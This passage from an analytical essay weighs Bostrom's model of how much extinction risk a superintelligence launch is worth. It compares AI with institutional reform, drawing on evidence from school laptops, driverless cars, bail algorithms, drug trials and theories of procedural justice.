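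So reform matters most where it could bring the same benefits as AI. Nobody thinks a better drug regulator would let people live for 1,400 years, so someone who expects AI to achieve this can largely ignore reform when deciding how much risk to accept. But much of the public case for AI concerns cheaper energy, faster drug approval and better-run governments, and reform is a serious alternative in those areas. A defender who relies on the 97 percent figure has to believe that AI would end ageing. The fact that AI already helps to find new drugs supports at most the modest case, in which the acceptable risk is far lower.

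Discounting also strengthens the case for reform, because many of reform's benefits arrive within a few decades, while most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, all 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years to someone deciding today.

### If medicine improves without superintelligence

According to Bostrom, effective anti-ageing treatments, from either weaker AI or ordinary medical research, could delay the best launch date "considerably", even before they exist. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because the added risk of death would be no greater than that of waiting less than 10 years at today's death rates.

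Bostrom then tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as human-level AI exists. If that happened today and the initial risk were 80 percent, the best pause would lengthen from about 6 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3. At an initial risk of 20 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the pause would stay at 1.3 years. He calls the overall effect fairly limited, partly because in his model most of the safety gains come early in the pause.

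When the paper appeared on an online forum, one critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is. He models safety research with several phases and eight scenarios and quantifies the uncertainty, but he only shows what would follow if people came to live longer without superintelligence. The main results therefore read as if the chance of this were close to zero. Another participant replied in his defense that the critic had overlooked the section on changing death rates, where Bostrom models this possibility and finds that it favors a longer wait.

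The defence shows that Bostrom didn't ignore the alternative, but it doesn't supply the missing probability. He doubts that death rates will fall quickly around the time human-level AI arrives, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden change then is more likely to be for the worse, through new weapons or war. But these reasons concern a short period, and the critic asked about the next 20 to 40 years. For the Comparison premise, the missing probability is the most important number the paper leaves out, because it would estimate how well the alternatives to superintelligence will do.

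### The people the average leaves out

The sharpest published reply is *Full speed ahead!* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risks of AI. Häggström credits Bostrom with a large influence on his own views and says Bostrom's paper came as a shock. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that Bostrom is only working out what follows if only existing people count.

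The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom states his restriction in the subtitle and the abstract, so he is open about how it limits the calculation. But the abstract opens by saying, without qualification, that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery. This analogy depends on the restriction as much as the tables do, and many more people will hear the analogy than read the tables.

Counting the lives of future people lowers the acceptable risk considerably. Suppose, in a calculation that is not Bostrom's, that humanity would last 10,000 more years at its present size without AI, or about 10,000 future years of life for each person now alive. If we count those years equally, and successful AI would neither add to them nor take any away, the acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 12 percent. It would be higher if AI protected humanity from other dangers, as Bostrom hopes, and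 lower if humanity had longer to live. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction.

Few people give future generations as much weight as the living, and governments certainly don't. But people probably care at least a little whether humanity ends with them. Häggström says that he cares about future generations, and that the paper leaves out this preference because it considers concern only for people alive today. He also suspects that if we asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent.

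Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the risk could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. This raises another difficulty, because in the simplest model, killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years is exactly as good as taking a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Hardly anyone would accept the first option, and the second is arguably worse because it would probably leave no one to carry on.

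Averages also hide conflicts between people who are alive now. In the modest case, where AI adds 20 years to each life, an 80-year-old with 10 years left gains on average from a launch at any risk below 67 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25 percent. At a 50 percent risk, the older person would gain 5 years on average and the younger would lose 20. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain. He concludes that this is a reason to hurry if policy gives priority to the worst off.

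That conclusion holds only if the worst off receive the treatment. The model gives everyone the same 1,400 years, and Bostrom leaves wider questions about who would benefit outside the scope of his paper. If only one person in ten received the longer life and the others kept their 40 years, launching would still raise the average at any risk up to 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain. Whether a cure reaches the worst off would depend on prices, patents and health services, so the benefits of AI depend partly on the institutions it is supposed to make up for.

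A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation is the patient's best chance. Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. But the minority would die too if the launch went wrong, and no existing institution could hold a worldwide vote. His objection still counts against any claim that building superintelligence is permissible just because the odds are good.

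### Reform now and AI later

Societies rarely have to make a permanent choice between AI and reform. They can improve their institutions now and build advanced AI when it is safer. To justify building it now, advocates usually have to show that doing so is better than this plan, rather than better than reform without ever building AI.

Bostrom's timing model can be adapted to estimate the benefit of combining institutional reform with AI. In the earlier example, the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, there is no discounting, and people can expect 1,400 more years of life if the launch succeeds. The best wait is 9.4 years, which gives an average life expectancy of about 910 years. If a reform immediately raises life expectancy without AI from 40 years to 50, the best wait becomes 11.2 years, the risk at launch drops from 19 to 15 percent, and average life expectancy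 rises to about 957 years. A reform that adds 10 years without AI therefore adds almost 50 with it, because more people survive until the launch and can wait for a safer one.

A reform that speeds up safety work does far better. If it raised the rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year, the best wait before launch would be only 3.9 years, the risk at launch would be about 3 percent, and life expectancy would exceed 1,200 years. So even on assumptions that strongly favour AI, the model gives good reasons for reform, especially of how people develop and test AI.

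There is also a reason to reform institutions first. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that technology can uncover dangers faster than societies can defend against them, because many defences "move at the speed of institutional change, not technological change". His example is fire, which we manage through measures such as building materials, fire codes and detection rather than by making matches safe. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures in 2014. He thinks markets supply safety well when customers notice the harm immediately, as they do with plane crashes, but badly when it appears late or falls on other people, as he expects many harms from superintelligence to do. Nielsen admits that nobody yet has a convincing programme for dealing with these harms, so putting reform first is not a finished plan either.

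Waiting can also have option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose AI would give us 60 years instead of 40, and the risk of annihilation is either 10 percent or 90 percent, with even odds. The average risk is 50 percent, so launching now yields 30 years on average and never launching yields 40. If we could find out with a quick test which risk we face, we could launch only if it were the lower one. We would then get 54 years on average in the safer case and keep our 40 in the other, for an overall average of 47. The chance to find out before deciding therefore adds 7 years compared with never launching.

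With a prize of 1,400 years, the same test would be worthless if the only choices were to launch now or never, because launching would raise life expectancy even at a 90 percent risk. Information has option value only when it might change what we do. Bostrom's model of safety testing includes a third choice, to keep working on the system. The decision-maker doesn't know at first which of seven values, from 1 to 99 percent, the risk takes, and runs a series of tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. Compared with fixing a launch date in advance, testing shortens the average wait in four of his eight scenarios and lengthens it in the other four. The gains are small, at most 3.6 percent of expected utility, but he assumed infrequent and rather insensitive tests. He adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act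 on the results.

Waiting preserves the option to launch AI later, while a launch can't be undone, but people who die in the meantime lose that option. A society that plans to reform first and build AI later may also behave like Professor Procrastinate and do neither. Bostrom worries that those in charge could keep finding reasons to postpone the launch, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or hardening into a permanent ban. The list helps correct the nirvana fallacy, but a fair comparison would also list the ways a hurried launch by real companies could go wrong short of killing everyone, which the model leaves out.

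A pause troubles him least when a single developer well ahead of its rivals uses up its lead on extra precautions, since that needs no regulator and ends by itself. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. A longer pause would require an agreement between competitors or governments, and anyone who is sure that institutions will fail has little reason to expect one.

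## Evidence on whether AI works where institutions do not

Bostrom's model assumes that a successful launch would bring much longer lives, and calculates how much risk that gain is worth. The assumption is a version of the Efficacy premise, that advanced AI would end the harm. Nobody can test the premise directly yet, but there is one detailed argument for it and a good deal of evidence about weaker AI and older technology.

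### The returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the world that AI might bring "if everything goes right". He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

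He doesn't think such a country could do everything at once. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way a task may be short of something other than intelligence. He therefore asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit them:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
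- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can.
- Constraints from humans, such as the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- The laws of physics.

He expects intelligence to find ways round most of these limits eventually, though not round physics.

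Amodei's strongest claims are about biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of progress in the field, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, though he calls his figures guesses. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that talent is scarce, but it is weaker evidence for the tenfold estimate, because almost any discovery looks overdue once somebody has made it.

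He is less confident about anything that depends on institutions. He expects perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but warns that plans for their economies must account for corruption and weak government. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because AI can help both sides of a conflict and seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that AI might help judges to be impartial and citizens to claim the benefits they are owed, but concedes that these ideas may be "unrealistically utopian".

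So one of AI's most prominent advocates firmly defends the Efficacy premise for disease but barely defends it for war and bad government, the areas where people complain most about institutions.

### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studies technology in poor countries, gives a more general reason for doubt in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011). He argues that technology multiplies what people and institutions already intend and are able to do, but "cannot substitute for missing institutional capacity and human intent".

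Suppose one health ministry can treat 10,000 patients a month and another can treat 2,000. If software let each treat 5,000 more, the weaker ministry would gain more in proportion. If software instead doubled what each can do, they would treat 20,000 and 4,000, and the gap between them would grow from 8,000 to 16,000. Doubling would not help a ministry that treats nobody, and it would also increase a corrupt ministry's ability to steal.

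Toyama gives three reasons to expect multiplication. Richer people have better access to technology, they have more skill and better connections with which to use it, and people differ in what they want it for. To illustrate the second, he argues that an academic would raise more money for charity in a day than a poor farmer with the same internet-connected computer.

In 2008 Peru's government began giving schools cheap, sturdy laptops from One Laptop per Child, a project conceived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* reports that a randomised trial found no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 rural primary schools over ten years, which gave teachers more time to learn how to use the machines. The government had chosen 296 of the schools at random to receive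 laptops. The study found no significant effect on academic performance, on completing primary or secondary school, or on enrolling at university. It found some evidence that fewer pupils moved up a grade in the schools given laptops.

An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), rules out average gains above 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade mathematics and 0.03 in reading, both of which are tiny. Pupils did get much better at using the laptops. Their teachers were more likely to have had training, but were no more skilled with computers than other teachers and used the laptops little in class.

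This is what Toyama would predict for schools with weak teaching, although it doesn't test his whole thesis. The average effect could be zero even if the better schools gained, as they should have if technology multiplies capacity. The control schools also acquired some laptops, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would tend to shrink any difference. In another study of Peruvian schools, internet access raised scores only slightly after one year but by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five. Perhaps schools can build the capacity to use a tool once they have it.

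Toyama's thesis also risks becoming true by definition. According to a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, technological progress helped cut absolute poverty in developing countries from 29 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2004. Toyama, writing in Communications of the ACM, accepts that M-PESA, a mobile payment service, has raised incomes in some rural areas. If every success counts as proof that the capacity already existed, no evidence could count against him. To test the thesis, researchers would have to measure capacity before the technology arrives.

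Recent AI projects run into many of the same obstacles. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, cite a finding that 72 percent of projects applying AI to social problems never leave research and development. To find out why, they interviewed 26 researchers, who described universities that reward papers more than months of engineering work and partner organisations with conflicting incentives. Most of the interviewees worked at universities in rich countries, so a company with money and engineers might do better.

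An emergency call centre in Ohio adopted automatic translation for text messages in 55 languages. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit on which native speakers tried it. In Arabic, the system handled only the formal variety, which people rarely use in texts. It read Nepali only in Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The centre's staff had received no data on its accuracy. One visit is a small test, but Court and colleagues also rightly point out that people tend to compare such systems with having no translation at all. That comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the law already requires emergency services to provide language access and the city provides human interpreters for voice calls.

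Amodei could accept nearly all of this and still disagree about advanced AI. A laptop needs a teacher, but he expects AI to design experiments and direct laboratories itself, so it would add capacity as well as multiply what already exists. The ministry that can treat only 2,000 patients might then get the planners and doctors it lacks. This is a serious reply to Toyama's point about skill, but a weaker reply to his point about motivation, because a minister who wants to sell the medicine can ignore good advice from a machine as easily as from a civil servant.

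### Road deaths

AI has one of its best records on the roads. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has offered the public driverless rides since 2020. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. It compares the crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal government over 56.7 million driverless miles with police and mileage data for human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and no type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

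Waymo has since extended its own figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The benchmark for all injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32 percent that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

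An independent check found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher. Waymo's own page shows 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the method of comparison. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

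Newer cars apparently do not explain why Waymo has fewer injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

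But American drivers are an easy standard to beat. Streetsblog's (2026) headline on the IIHS study called the human safety bar "way too low". About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or nearly 12 in every 100,000. In Sweden 213 people died, or about 2 in every 100,000. Americans drive more, but even per mile their death rate is nearly three times Sweden's.

Sweden adopted the Vision Zero policy in 1997. Its planners assume that drivers will make mistakes, so they try to keep those mistakes from killing anyone, for example by putting barriers between opposing lanes, replacing junctions with roundabouts and lowering speeds where cars meet pedestrians. Annual road deaths in Sweden have fallen by about 60 percent from 541 in 1997, while American road deaths fell by about 6 percent. The policy doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sweden was already safer, cars improved everywhere,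 and the two countries differ in many other ways. Still, Sweden's large reduction in deaths using current means undermines the inference in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) that such means leave little room for improvement. The paper bases that inference on the American death rate, which has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

If driverless cars cut deaths by 90 percent for every mile they replace, which is an optimistic assumption, they would have to replace about 74 percent of all driving to reduce American deaths by two thirds, roughly to Sweden's rate per mile. Americans drive some 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's entire record is less than one ten-thousandth of that. At the national average, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. Waymo's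 benchmarks also leave out freeways, and its cars don't serve the rural roads where around two in five American road deaths happen.

AI drives more safely than people in these cities, and reform has cut deaths across a whole country. A government can pursue both. Driverless cars would still need institutions to monitor them. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, and its president says the data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash each fleet has, which doesn't require mileage, but this method can't measure how often any fleet crashes.

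### Bail

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial. The judge is predicting what the defendant will do, and computers are often better than people at prediction.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared a program's decisions about which defendants to jail before trial with those of judges, using about 758,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The program estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court, the only risk New York law told judges to consider. Nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, though their cases are similar. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and let the program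 choose which of them to jail until it was jailing as many people as a strict judge would. They then compared the program's results with those of the strict judges.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" simulated bail decisions using a program that ranks defendants by risk. In the simulation, the program could cut failures to appear by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Both figures assume that the program's ranking decides who goes to jail.

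In Kentucky, a 2011 law had already required judges to consider a risk score, calculated from a fairly simple checklist, and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose slightly. Because she compared periods before and after a law that changed several things at once, she could not isolate the effect of the score, but it plainly didn't produce anything like the gains in the simulation.

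New Jersey changed much more. From January 2017 it almost abolished money bail, gave judges a risk score, set deadlines for trials and began supervising released defendants. Voters had already amended the state constitution to let judges detain dangerous people without bail. According to the state's courts, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 44 percent from the end of 2015 to the end of 2018. Between the 2014 and 2017 groups, the share of released defendants charged with a new serious offence rose only from 12.7 to 13.7 percent, while the share who came to court fell from 92.7 to 89.4 percent. Part of the fall in the jail population came before the law took effect, and nobody knows how much of the rest was due to the score. But Kentucky also had a score, so the score alone can't explain why New Jersey did so much better.

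Later research makes it harder to blame the whole problem on judges' reluctance to follow algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which giving a judge the algorithm's score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail. Following the score alone would have done worse than the judge. The Wisconsin score was another simple checklist, so a better program might succeed, but the superiority of algorithms here is less settled than the New York simulation suggested.

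New York tried a cheaper way to reduce missed court dates. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports that redesigning the summons form cut them by about 13 percent and that text message reminders cut them by about 21 percent. The people studied faced only minor charges, so we can't assume the same effect on defendants who might go to jail. Still, the reminders lowered people's chance of missing court, which the prediction program had treated as fixed.

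### New medicines

Amodei expects the most from AI in medicine, where it has already sped up part of the work. The company Insilico Medicine says it took 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to choosing a candidate drug for a fatal lung disease. In a trial of the drug in 71 patients, published in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is promising, but only 18 patients were on the highest dose.

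*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) gives a standard breakdown of the steps, which we can use to see how much time this saves. The paper is old, but the order of the steps hasn't changed.

| Stage | Typical time | If AI finds the candidate in 18 months | If AI does everything before trials instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate drug | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 0 |
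| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | 1 year | 0 |
| Human trials | 6.5 years | 6.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total | 13.5 years | 10.5 years | 8 years |

Human trials and approval take about 60 percent of the time needed to develop a drug. Insilico's pace would shorten the whole process by about a fifth. Even if an AI instantly completed all the work that comes before human trials, trials and approval would still take eight years.

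AI might help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. Paul and colleagues put the usual rate at about 54 percent. If success rates in later phases stayed the same, that improvement would raise a drug's overall chance of approval from about 12 percent to about 19 percent. But only 4 of 10 had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. The samples are small, and the companies picked which drugs to test.

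Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a large study to detect any benefit. The statistics support him. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group and an effect of 0.4 requires only 100, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients. But however well a drug works, researchers must watch about 3,000 patients without seeing a side effect to be reasonably sure that it strikes fewer than one in 1,000. A more effective drug also doesn't shorten the wait for effects that take ten years to appear.

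The response to Covid-19 showed how institutions can shorten the remaining delay. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the American regulator authorised it in December. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages they would normally run one after another. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial enrolled patients through ordinary hospitals with very little paperwork, and found in less than 100 days that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among the sickest. These examples don't show that every trial could go so fast, because in 2020 patients were plentiful, outcomes came quickly and funding was ample. But if the aim is to get cures sooner, it would be odd to spend heavily on the 40 percent of the process that AI is shortening and ignore the other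 60 percent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They argue that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously without a matching growth in progress, so producing papers faster may not help. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the tollbooth. They also fear that AI will flood science with errors and let researchers make good predictions from bad theories, as astronomers once did by adding more circles to an Earth-centred model. They had earlier collected 294 papers in 17 fields affected by one kind of mistake, in which information from the test data leaks into a model's training.

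There is some evidence for their worry. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while AI research covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. AI may not have caused the extra papers, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. The study is better evidence that output can rise while breadth falls than that progress is slowing. The worry also applies less to medicines than to most of science, because a bad theory about a drug is eventually tested in a trial. That is a reason to be careful about which parts of the trial system are abolished for speed.

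### Vaccines and reading lessons

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed an explanation for this kind of pattern in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008). They asked why vaccination had done so much against disease when a century of research had done so little for the teaching of reading. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, their answer was that a technology is likely to solve a social problem if it largely contains the link between cause and effect, if people can judge its results by fairly uncontroversial standards, and if research can build on a standard technique that already works.

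A vaccine acts mostly inside the body, so it succeeds even in what one paper calls "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading method, by contrast, works only through a teacher, and experts still disagree about which method is best.

| Problem | Does the technology contain the solution? | Can people agree on whether it works? | Is there a working technique to build on? |
|---|---|---|---|
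| Vaccination | Largely | Mostly | Yes |
| Teaching children to read | No, it depends on the teacher | No | No |
| Driverless cars | Yes, once people use them | Mostly, by counting crashes | Yes, in the cities served |
| Risk scores for bail | No, it depends on the judge | No, people weigh liberty and crime differently | Only in part |
| AI for new medicines | The drug does, but the search for it does not | Yes, through trials | Yes for some kinds of drug |

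The rules fit the cases fairly well, and they also fit Amodei's lower confidence about government than about biology. AI can also help create a fix instead of being the fix itself. If AI helped invent a single-dose malaria vaccine, the vaccine would pass all three tests and would do more for a country with weak clinics than advice to its health ministry would.

The rules are a rough guide drawn mainly from two examples. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using them to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing and making policy. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* adds that developers should look for unwanted effects and involve the people who will live with them. Even vaccines depend partly on institutions. Although the measles vaccine remained as effective as before, vaccination among American children starting school fell from about 95 percent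 in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, and in 2025 the country had more than 2,000 cases, the most in over 30 years.

### Much more capable AI

A defender of the remedy argument may say that this evidence concerns tools, such as laptops and checklists, that are much weaker than a country of geniuses. Such a country, if it existed, might remove the obstacles that held those tools back. Amodei suggests that AI could build better models of human biology, so that drugs would need fewer rounds of trials. The table of drug development times doesn't rule this out, because it holds the trials fixed. One online critic complained that Amodei was too cautious, since he seems to expect AI to stay at about the level of the best humans for years.

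It is fair to object that today's failures tell us little about advanced AI, but then a defender can't count today's successes as strong evidence for it either. Waymo's cars are specialised machines that took eleven years to reach the public, under regulators who could take them off the road. Their record is a good argument for more driverless cars. Like the estimates for better power grids, it gives little support for building a general system that exceeds people at most intellectual work.

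Some obstacles also have little to do with intelligence. American engineers can already read Swedish engineers' reports on how to build safer roads. New Jersey's voters had to amend the state constitution before judges could do without money bail. A far more capable AI might draft a better amendment or persuade more people to vote for it, but someone would still need the authority to pass it. Amodei says he doesn't think governments will or should hand economic policy to an AI, even one that could run it well. On his view, then, the people who now fail to act on good advice would still decide whether to follow the AI's advice.

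## Problems in which the process is part of the solution

In the early 2000s Americans began to argue about who should receive kidney transplants. The rules took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably give them. Critics thought the rules were unfair to older people and ignored how urgently some patients needed help. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts, patients and advocates spent 20 years and many rounds of public consultation arriving at a formula that weighs ten factors, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

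If an AI found a way to grow kidneys in a laboratory, the shortage would end, nobody would have to choose between patients, and few people would care how the AI had done it. Deciding who gets kidneys while they are scarce is a different problem. If a company announced that its AI had worked out the correct order of the waiting list, the patients near the bottom would want to know what "correct" meant and who had asked the company to decide.

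The Problem premise requires only that a problem does grave harm. We should also ask whether we can describe the problem without mentioning how people settle it. We can do this for malaria and the shortage of kidneys, but not for a disputed election. People would not accept an opinion poll in place of the vote, even if the poll were certain to identify the right winner.

### Cakes, trials and bets

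In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result.

In perfect procedural justice, we know what a fair result would be and have a procedure that is certain to produce it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally. If the person who cuts the cake has to take the last piece, they will cut equal slices to get as much as they can.

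A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. We know what the result should be, since the court should convict the defendant only if they committed the crime. But no set of rules guarantees this, and a court can convict an innocent person even if everyone follows the rules.

Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for judging the result. If people make fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure, so we can't defend a distribution by saying that fair bets could have produced it.

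AI could help with the first two. A machine could cut the cake, and a program that told the guilty from the innocent better than juries do would be an improvement on one measure of a good trial. But suppose ten families have an equal claim to one house and agree to draw lots. If an AI simply gives the house to the seventh family, it has not solved their problem, even though that family might have won the draw, because the other nine never had a chance.

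Most political problems are mixed. In the earlier example, the ten countries gain 70 units between them if they all cut their emissions. An engineer can try to make the 70 larger. But the countries could divide the gain in countless ways by paying one another, and many of these divisions would leave every country better off than if nobody cut. They cannot work out which division to choose by calculating emissions. Rawls thought many questions of social and economic policy were like this. He held that justice rules out some laws, and that among the rest the just law is whichever one a fairly constituted legislature has actually passed.

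### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund, whose argument about unwillingness came up earlier, has also asked why we shouldn't put the people who know best in charge. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the reasoning that Estlund wanted to resist:

1. There are standards for judging public decisions that don't depend on how anyone made them.
2. Some people are better than others at knowing what meets those standards.
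3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore decisions are more likely to be legitimate if an expert elite makes them.

A decision is legitimate, in this sense, if the people who make it have the right to impose it on others. Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he attacks the third step, arguing that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. In his view, a government has to justify its power in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens will disagree about who the experts are.

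Danaher makes a similar argument about "algocracy", by which he means government organised around computer algorithms that limit how people can take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room on the shelves. Workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. This may be acceptable in a warehouse, but he thinks it would not be if a tax authority told citizens only that its system is good at finding tax evaders. Because the authority can use force against them, citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors the system uses.

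He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which could help understaffed tax offices find evaders and might be less biased than officials. He favours a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both results and procedure count. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever doing so made its verdicts more accurate. And a purely procedural view would let a government defend a disastrous decision by saying it had consulted everyone.

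Danaher's demand for understanding may be too strict, since few citizens understand the tax code or the models that central banks use. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues instead that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. The paper adds that these duties don't seem to bind algorithms as they bind human rulers, so critics of algocracy need new arguments. But the existing arguments may need little change, because the officials who choose to use an algorithm still have their duties.

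Democracies already give a good deal of power to experts. In many countries a central bank sets interest rates without asking voters, under a law that parliament passed and can change. A government could probably give some decisions to an AI on the same terms. The AI's skill would be a reason to give it that power, but its right to use it would come from parliament.

### Rehak's three cases

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025), Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, raises a related objection to the idea that AI can produce "apolitical" solutions to political problems. He compares three uses of AI.

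The first is maintaining machines. An AI can monitor a machine's vibrations and sounds and detect when a part is likely to fail, so the owner can choose a convenient time for repairs. Hardly anyone objects to the goal or the method.

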